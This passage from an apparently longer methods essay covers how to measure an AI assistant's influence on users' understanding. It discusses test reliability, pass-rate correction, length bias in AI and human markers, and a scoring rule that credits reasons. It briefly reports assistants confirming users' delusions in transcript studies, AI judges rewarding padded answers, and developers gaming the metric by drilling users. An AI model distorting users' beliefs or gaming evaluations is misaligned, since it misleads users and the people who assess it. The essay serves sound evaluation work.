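A reliability of 0.4 means that 40% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between users and 60% from luck. When the tester adds up the scores on four questions, the lasting differences affect each score in the same direction, so their variance grows 16-fold, from 0.4 to 6.4. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so the variance due to luck grows only fourfold, from 0.6 to 2.4. Lasting differences therefore account for 6.4 of the total variance of 8.8, which gives a reliability of about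 0.73.

By the same formula, the tester would need six questions to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 14 to reach 0.90. The formula assumes that the questions are equally good, measure the same thing and don't lead users to repeat the same error. Four versions of the screening problem with different numbers would break the last assumption, because a user who misreads "false-positive rate" would get all four wrong. Most users will be exhausted long before they have given 14 explanations, so the practical way to lengthen the test is to add short transfer problems.

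### Fluency, nerves and prior knowledge

Asking more questions reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it doesn't help if every question rewards the wrong skill. Spoken exams, for example, might reward fluent English. Among nine students in *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers* (2024), those who considered themselves intermediate or fluent speakers averaged 10.2 out of 12, compared with 9.5 for the others. But among the seven who reported a score on a standard English test, those with higher English scores did worse on the oral exam. With so few students, neither result is strong evidence.

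Nerves may also make the scores less reliable. In surveys by Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 83% of students in autumn and 63% in spring found the AI examination more stressful than a written one. One student reported knowing the material but struggling to express it in English under pressure. Typed answers without a visible clock would probably suit users better.

The best check of validity is to give the test to people whose understanding the tester already knows. This is hard with familiar subjects, since people who have had no lesson may know the answer anyway. Challen and Zilles had a similar problem with AI models playing ignorant students, because the models' answers could include knowledge from their training. They solved it by inventing the Korvath Procedure, a fictional method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself.

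A tester could do the same with human volunteers and an invented rule. One group would learn the rule and its reasons until each person could explain them to an expert in a long interview. Another group would learn only the conclusion. If the second group often passes the short test, people can pass it without understanding the rule.

### Correcting the pass rate

Suppose this check shows that 80% of people who understand pass the test, and 10% of people who don't understand pass too. If 50 of 100 users understand their belief, 40 of them will pass, along with five of the other 50. The observed pass rate is 45%, although the true rate is 50%. To correct it, the tester subtracts the false-pass rate and divides by the difference between the two groups' pass rates:

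true rate = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction when an AI marks answers as right or wrong. It comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The raw pass rate can also be too high, and with these error rates it overstates understanding whenever fewer than a third of users understand.

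The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the 80% and the 10% are themselves estimates. Suppose the tester estimated them from 50 people of each kind and then tested 400 users. The raw pass rate of 45% has a 95% interval of about 40% to 50%. The corrected rate of 50% has an interval of about 38% to 63%, using the formula of Lee and colleagues.

For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected figure can be further from the truth on average than the raw one. It also warns that using the same correction for two groups can bias a comparison if their error rates differ. For example, users who don't understand may pass more often after talking to an assistant than after reading a leaflet, because they have picked up its phrases. If 20% of them pass after the chat and 10% after the leaflet, and half of each group understands, the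 pass rates are 50% and 45%. Correcting both with the 10% figure gives 57% and 50%, so the assistant appears to be 7 points better when there is no difference. The tester should therefore measure the error rates separately for each source.

### When the test changes the user

Explaining a belief can improve a user's understanding of it and make the reasons easier to remember. Challen and Zilles did not measure whether their examination improved students' understanding, so a high grade could partly result from the examination itself.

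Explaining a belief can also entrench it, because listing reasons for a claim may make people feel more committed to it. A tester can check for this by recording users' confidence before and after the explanation and comparing the change with that of people who spent the same time on an unrelated task. This works best if the assistant has given wrong answers to some users, chosen at random. Growing confidence in a wrong answer is a sign of entrenchment, whereas users who grow more confident in a right answer might have learned something.

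The cleanest way to keep one test from affecting another is to give each user only one. With 400 users, the tester can randomly assign 100 to explain the belief, 100 to solve new problems, 100 to face counterarguments and 100 to take only the delayed test. The other tests then can't influence the average score on each test, but the tester can't tell whether the same people would pass all four.

After writing their explanation, some users should take the transfer problems and counterarguments in random order, to show whether taking one test affects scores on the other. If 60% solve the problems when they come first and 70% solve them after the counterarguments, working through the counterarguments probably taught them something.

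A delayed test calls for four groups, formed by crossing the source of the belief with whether users explained it on the first day. Suppose these percentages can explain the screening result a month later:

| Source | Explained it on the first day | Did not explain it on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 55% | 40% |
| Leaflet | 35% | 30% |

Taking the first test raised scores by 15 points among the assistant's users and by 5 among the leaflet's readers. This widened the assistant's lead from 10 points among people who didn't take it to 20 among those who did. Ordinary users don't take a test after a chat, so the 10-point lead is the better estimate of what the assistant does for them.

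### When the four tests disagree

An explanation, a near transfer problem and a pair of counterarguments should give similar results if they depend on the same reasons, are about equally hard and are given on the same day. Results from the delayed test or a far transfer problem, such as the one about bank fraud, may differ.

Two tests of the same ability will correlate only weakly if luck has a large effect on the scores. The highest correlation to expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If each has a reliability of 0.4, this is √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.4. A tester who finds a correlation of 0.35 between explanations and transfer problems therefore can't conclude that they measure different abilities. If each test had a reliability of 0.73, the same correlation would be good evidence of different abilities.

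When a single user's explanation and problem-solving scores disagree, the simplest response is to repeat the test with new questions. A user who explains the screening result well but fails one problem may have slipped, while one who fails three more has probably memorised the explanation. Disagreements between group averages are more informative because luck affects them less. If the assistant's users explain the result better than leaflet readers but solve no more new problems, the assistant may have improved their wording but not their understanding. If they solve more problems but explain the result no better, markers may be overlooking correct reasons given in plain language.

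### Comparing groups before judging individuals

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the test has a reliability of 0.73. A user's score would vary by chance from one such test to another, with a standard deviation of 20 × √(1 − 0.73), or about 10 points. If a user scores 60, their average over many such tests could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80, so the tester can't say with much confidence whether they would normally reach a pass mark of 50.

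The same test works much better for comparing groups. With 100 randomly assigned users in each group, the difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. A lenient marker won't distort the comparison much if the same marker reads both groups' answers, mixed together and without labels. The tester can reasonably use these scores to decide whether an assistant explains better than a leaflet or an earlier version of itself.

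A pass rate also shouldn't be used to judge individual users. If only ten of 100 users understand, eight of them will pass a test with the error rates above, along with nine of the 90 who don't understand. Nine of the 17 passes are therefore false, for the same reason that most positive results are false when a disease is rare.

Judging an individual user requires more questions, a second session and a person to review doubtful cases. The number of reviews depends heavily on what counts as doubtful. In spring 2026, Ipeirotis and Rizakos referred an exam to a person when the AI graders disagreed by more than a set amount, which would have applied to one of 37 students. AlGhamdi mainly flagged papers within two marks of a grade boundary, and 46 of 60 needed review. A test of beliefs with one pass mark would have fewer borderline cases than an exam with several grades. Reviewing only the cases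 where markers disagree would miss many of them, because markers can agree perfectly about an answer that the user would not have given the next day.

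## Adding the results to an influence metric without rewarding length

An influence metric is a number that summarises how much, and in what way, an AI system changes its users' beliefs. To include understanding in the metric, testers have to score users' written explanations. The scores will be misleading if markers have a length bias, meaning that they tend to give longer answers higher marks for their length alone. If users had picked up an assistant's habit of writing at length, the assistant would then seem to have taught them more.

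### How length affects marks

Longer answers usually get higher marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared marks with word counts in three collections of student essays. Both people and Llama 3.1 70B, an AI model released in 2024, marked each essay.

| Essays | Correlation of length with people's marks | Correlation of length with the AI's marks |
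|---|---|---|
| American school essays, one overall mark | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Essays by learners of English, three separate marks | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Essays by learners of English, six separate marks | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Marks were much more closely related to length when people gave one overall mark. This is some evidence for marking each part of an explanation separately, although the essays and their writers differed too.

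Even a fair marker will tend to give longer answers higher marks, because a user who gives three reasons needs more words than a user who gives one. A correlation between length and score is therefore not in itself a bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with answers written by two AI models and marked by six AI judges. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But one model's answers were more than twice as long as the other's, and the two models' average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868 out of 1. The judges had been rewarding answers that covered more of the marking scheme, which happened to be longer.

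To find a length bias, a tester has to change the length while keeping the quality the same, which is hard. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, had 84 trainee teachers mark short, medium and long essays to which experts had given the same marks. The trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 points out of 5 and the long ones 2.70. The trainees may have been biased against long essays, or the experts may have been too generous to them, in which case the long essays were worse and the trainees were right. The same researchers found that length explained a further 24% of the variation in expert marks after they had allowed for the students' ability in English.

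Padding an existing answer avoids this problem because the reasons in it stay the same. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) padded 545 short answers about how to handle situations such as a quarrel between colleagues. An automated system based on AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
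| Repeat the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| Restate the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |

Repetition lowered the scores slightly, although Walsh and Ivan cite an older system in which it raised them by almost a full point. The stock sentence raised the scores a little. For the screening result, a similar sentence might be "It is always important to consider the base rate", which a user can write without understanding the result.

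AI markers also differ in how they respond to length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five AI models 50 answers, each paired with a padded version almost three times as long. A fair judge would have called each pair a tie. The figures below are the share of pairs in which each model preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Model | Preference for the padded answer |
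|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points |

All five models usually preferred a complete answer to a copy that had been cut short, so even the two that did not favour padding could tell when extra words added something. Newer models may behave differently, and a tester can't assume one marker is fair because another was. Four of the five also strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content, so a tester should remove the formatting before marking.

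### A scoring rule

The following rule gives credit for reasons and none for length:

1. Before reading any answers, write a list of the key reasons.
2. Give one point for each key reason, however often the user states it.
3. Take off one point for each false or contradictory claim that affects the argument, but don't let the total fall below zero.
4. Limit answers to 200 words, and tell users that a short answer can earn full marks.
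5. Check the markers by having them score padded and shortened copies of real answers.

The first two steps follow a method for testing search systems. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes how assessors listed the facts that a good definition should contain and credited each fact once, even if a system returned it several times. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade law examinations, recommends giving credit for arguments rather than bare results. In the screening example, "the result is probably false" therefore earns nothing, because it is the belief that the user has to explain. The key reasons are:

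- Nearly everyone who takes the test is healthy.
- The test wrongly flags a small share of healthy people.
- That small share is more people than all the ill people the test detects.

The deduction stops users from writing down everything they can think of. Voorhees points out that a system that returned every document it had would get a perfect score if scoring counted only the facts it included. Schools already use a similar deduction. AQA's *Exploring common misunderstandings in GCSE science* (2023), a British exam board's guide for teachers, explains that a wrong statement can cancel a correct one and that repeating the question earns no marks.

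How large the deduction should be depends on how much guessing the tester is willing to tolerate. Suppose a user adds a guess that has a probability p of being a key reason and otherwise costs d points. On average the guess changes the score by:

p − (1 − p) × d

Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is greater than d / (1 + d). *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) deducts half a point on some kinds of question, so a guess is worthwhile if its chance of being right is more than one in three. With a one-point deduction, the chance has to be more than one in two.

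*Eat Your Precision* (2026) recommends still larger deductions for training AI systems, so that each error loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by adding more content. This is probably too harsh for people, who make slips and don't practise against the marking scheme thousands of times. Graders should still deduct nothing for a slightly misremembered false-positive rate.

### A short answer and a long one

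One user explains the screening result in 25 words: "Nearly everyone screened is healthy. The test wrongly flags about a tenth of them, which is far more people than the few who are ill." This explanation contains all three key reasons and scores 3.

Another user writes 180 words, which a marker could divide up like this:

| Part of the answer | Words | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question and remarks that a positive result can be frightening | 45 | 0 |
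| Says three times, in different words, that hardly anyone has the disease | 40 | 1 |
| Says that the test sometimes flags healthy people | 15 | 1 |
| Says that the test is less accurate for rare diseases | 20 | −1 |
| Suggests staying calm and asking a doctor about a second test | 60 | 0 |
| **Total** | **180** | **1** |

The advice about a second test is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the first result is probably false. The user also never compares the number of healthy people who test positive with the number of ill people who do. A marker who grades by general impression might still prefer this answer because it is thorough, considerate and mostly true.

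Voorhees's method also penalised length. Systems could use 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each correct fact, and lost marks for going over. If the 180-word answer had 800 characters, its two correct reasons would allow it 200, and its score for concision would be 1 − (800 − 200)/800 = 0.25. The penalty makes sense for a search system that can return unlimited text. For people, the word limit and the deduction for errors are enough. Adding the penalty would replace a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones, and punish anyone who needs several attempts to put an idea into words.

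A statistical correction for length has a similar drawback. If users who understand a belief write more because they have more to say, the correction would take away some of the credit they have earned. It is better to use it as a check and report both the original and corrected scores. When *NoeVera* (2026) adjusted the scores of AI systems to what they would have been if every response had 1,240 words, the scores changed by less than 0.01.

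### Checking the markers

In the last step of the rule, the tester takes a random sample of real answers and writes five altered versions of each. One version repeats the answer, one restates the question, and one adds a stock phrase about base rates. A fourth cuts the filler but keeps every reason, and a fifth cuts one key reason. The markers should see these versions mixed in with other answers, without knowing which are which.

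The first four copies should get the same score as the original, and the last should get one point less. If padding raises the average score, the tester needs to change the instructions or the marker. If removing a reason makes no difference, the marker isn't scoring the reasons. Walsh and Ivan calculated that they needed at least 500 answers to measure the effect of padding to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. A smaller sample would still reveal a preference as strong as those of the Llama and Gemini models.

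### When the AI gives long explanations

An assistant's wordiness can distort the metric too, because a long explanation may make users more confident without helping them understand. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people an AI's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment with 179 people, answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words), or just a statement of how sure the AI was.

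People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had few ways of checking the explanations.

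*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation afterwards made them more confident but no more accurate. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), confidence rose after every style of AI advice, including styles that did not improve accuracy. But explanations don't always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident with either of two kinds of explanation or with none.

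Very long explanations might even get in the way. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

| What people saw | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved |
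|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 |
| Answer and summary | 6.11 | 8.07 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 |

People who saw the full reasoning did worst but thought they had done as well as the others. Length may not be the cause, because their explanations came from a different AI model and they had to press a button to see its answer. The first two groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5. The summaries made people trust the AI more but did not help them solve more problems.

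None of these experiments asked people to explain a belief afterwards. A tester could have the assistant give the count of 1,000 people in 60 words to a random half of users and in 300 words to the rest, then ask both groups to explain the belief. If the longer version raised confidence by 10 points but left test scores unchanged, the extra words would have persuaded people without teaching them anything. The metric should therefore count only what users can do, not how thorough the assistant's explanation looks or how well users feel they understand it.

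### Supported and unsupported beliefs

A belief is supported if its holder meets a pre-set standard on the tests, and unsupported otherwise. For the screening result, the standard might be at least two points out of three for the explanation, a correct answer to a new problem, and a minimum discrimination score. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as holding the belief, such as being at least 70% sure that the result is false.

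Suppose the tester randomly assigns people to assistant A, assistant B or a comparison group that uses neither. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the tester sorts each group into people who hold the belief with support, hold it without support, or don't hold it.

| Group | Supported | Unsupported | Do not hold the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Assistant A | 45% | 15% | 40% |
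| Assistant B | 25% | 45% | 30% |

Subtracting the comparison group's figures gives the effect of each assistant:

| Assistant | Supported belief | Unsupported belief | All belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +35 points | +5 points | +40 points |
| B | +15 points | +35 points | +50 points |

A metric that counted only changes of belief would rank B first, even though most of the belief B adds is unsupported and nearly all of what A adds is supported.

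Given the margin of error with 200 people in each group, B's 35 points of unsupported belief could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 43. A's 5 points could be anywhere from about −1 to 11, so A may not have added any unsupported belief. The tester should also correct the shares for users who wrongly pass or fail the tests.

A's 5 points are also a net figure. Some people who would have held the belief on trust anyway may have learned the reasons from A, while others may have newly taken the belief on trust. An assistant can therefore do good without changing anyone's mind, by teaching people the reasons for what they already believe. A before-and-after measure of belief would miss this.

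Combining the two effects into one number requires deciding how much an unsupported belief is worth. If a supported belief counts as 1 and an unsupported one as w, A scores 35 + 5w and B scores 15 + 35w, so B scores higher if w is more than two-thirds. Someone who mainly wants patients to reach the right conclusion might choose 0.9 and prefer B, while someone who wants patients to notice exceptions might choose 0.3 and prefer A. Publishing both effects is better because readers can then choose their own weight.

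The scheme is an illustration, not an established standard. Another tester could reasonably choose a different pass mark or divide users into more than three categories.

### Why everyone has to take the tests

Testing only the people who changed their minds would undo the random assignment, because different sources change the minds of different kinds of people.

Suppose a clinic's leaflet is so dry that it persuades only readers who are good with numbers. It changes the minds of 20 people in 100, and 18 of them can explain why. An assistant changes the minds of 60 people in 100, and 36 of them can explain why. The assistant has given twice as many people a belief they can support, but its pass rate among those who changed their minds is lower (60%, against 90% for the leaflet) because it also persuaded people whom the leaflet would not have. Comparing only the pass rates would make the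 leaflet seem better at explaining the result.

Testing only those who changed their minds also leaves out people who already held the belief and then learned the reasons for it. The safest procedure is to give everyone the same tests and use the number of people originally assigned to each group as the denominator for every percentage.

### Why truth needs its own column

A supported belief can still be false. Suppose the assistant tells users that the screening test has a false-positive rate of 9%, but the real rate is 0.1%. Only about one of the 990 healthy people would then test positive, along with nine of the ten who are ill, so about 90% of positive results would be true. A user who has followed the count of 1,000 people could explain the wrong conclusion perfectly and solve new problems with the same method, because the reasoning is sound and only the rate the assistant supplied is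 false.

The tester therefore has to record whether each claim is true, and try the assistants on false claims as well as true ones. If A and B each argued for a set of true claims and a set of false ones, the results might look like this:

| Assistant | Claim | Supported belief | Unsupported belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | +35 points | +5 points |
| A | False | +2 points | +8 points |
| B | True | +15 points | +35 points |
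| B | False | +3 points | +32 points |

B's users accept false claims on trust almost as readily as true ones, whereas A's users reject most false claims. This difference isn't visible in the results for true claims alone. For contested claims, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre, the tester can't fill in this column. The best substitute is to check the factual claims the assistant used and report how many were accurate.

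### Measures that read only the conversation

Estimating an AI's influence from chat transcripts is faster than testing people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt so far, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that go against their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

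About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, there were signs that some distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues warn that harm may have occurred without such signs, since people may not return to the chat to say what they did.

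A transcript can't show which users understood the screening result. Two users might ask the same question, receive the same correct explanation and reply "thanks", but only one might be able to explain it to a friend. Both conversations would get the lowest rating for distorting reality, because the assistant gave accurate information. Transcripts also can't show what users would have believed without the assistant, because there is no comparison group.

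Transcripts have the advantage of covering ordinary use, including rare and serious cases. An experiment with 1,000 people would on average contain fewer than one conversation with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, and creating such conversations on purpose would be wrong. The two methods therefore work best together. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. A tester could use results like these to choose topics for an experiment.

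User ratings are a worse substitute for tests. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. A metric based on satisfaction might therefore reward an assistant for the influence the tester is worried about.

### Teaching to the test

If developers know that others will judge their assistants by this metric, they may train the assistants to drill users in the key reasons. Users would then recite the reasons without being able to apply them. To guard against this, an independent tester should choose the claims, keep the list of key reasons private and write new transfer problems for every round. If users can solve problems that neither they nor the developer has seen, the drilling has taught them something useful and should count in the developer's favor.

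An assistant could still raise its score by turning every quick question into a lesson. If A's users spend ten minutes on the screening result and B's spend two, some people would sensibly choose B. Reporting users' average time alongside the other results lets readers see this difference.

Developers could also reduce unsupported belief by making an assistant so cautious that users believe nothing it says. Such an assistant would add no supported belief either, which is another reason to publish both figures.

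### The burden on users

The metric describes an assistant and not each of its users, so it can be measured with paid volunteers. Few people who ask a quick question about a test result would agree to write an explanation, solve problems and answer objections afterwards. Testing three groups of 200 volunteers, at 15 minutes per person, would take 150 hours of their time in total, which is little time for a system that millions of people use.

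The drawback is that volunteers may read more carefully than worried patients because they are being paid, or less carefully because nothing depends on the answer. Inviting a small random sample of real users would help check this, although those who accept will probably be more interested than those who decline.

### People with less schooling

Written tests can still favour practised writers even when the marking scheme ignores style. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which trainee teachers, told to grade only the content, gave lower marks to essays with spelling and grammar mistakes. In one collection of essays by learners of English, the AI model that Kucia and colleagues tested gave grammar marks about one point out of five lower than people did.

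Markers can learn to ignore spelling mistakes. Walsh and Ivan designed their system to disregard spelling, and average scores fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 when they randomly altered 30% of the characters in each answer. A tester can include misspelled copies of answers when checking the markers, and can let people answer aloud or in their first language.

Random assignment prevents some of the unfairness, because A, B and the comparison group will contain similar numbers of people with little schooling. But it doesn't correct for markers overlooking what those people understand. If an assistant's plain explanations help 40 in 100 people with little schooling to understand a belief, and half of those 40 fail because of how they write, the measured benefit will be only 20 points, half the real benefit to the people who may need the assistant most. The tester should report results separately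 by level of education, and use long interviews to check whether people who understand pass equally often at each level.

### When trusting the assistant is reasonable

The metric could also count sensible trust as a failure. Deference can be reasonable, as Sharma and colleagues point out. Whether B's unsupported beliefs are worth having depends on how often B is right.

The figures for true and false claims show how much this matters. B adds 50 points of belief when it argues for a true claim and 35 when it argues for a false one, while A adds 40 and 10. Suppose a false belief does as much harm as a true belief does good, and both assistants are right equally often. If that is a share q of the time, the average benefits are:

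- A: 40q − 10(1 − q)
- B: 50q − 35(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 71%. Above that, B's users are better off on average, despite understanding less. If a false belief does ten times as much harm as a true one does good, as it might when someone ignores a serious illness, B is better only if the assistants are right more than 96% of the time.

This calculation counts only whether beliefs are true, so it leaves out the value of noticing when circumstances change. It also assumes that users treat every answer alike, when many would ask a doctor before acting on a frightening one. The tester can check this assumption by asking users who fail the tests whether they think they know the reasons or are relying on the assistant. Someone who says "I took its word for it, and I'll check before I do anything" is much safer holding an unsupported belief than someone who wrongly thinks they could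 explain it.
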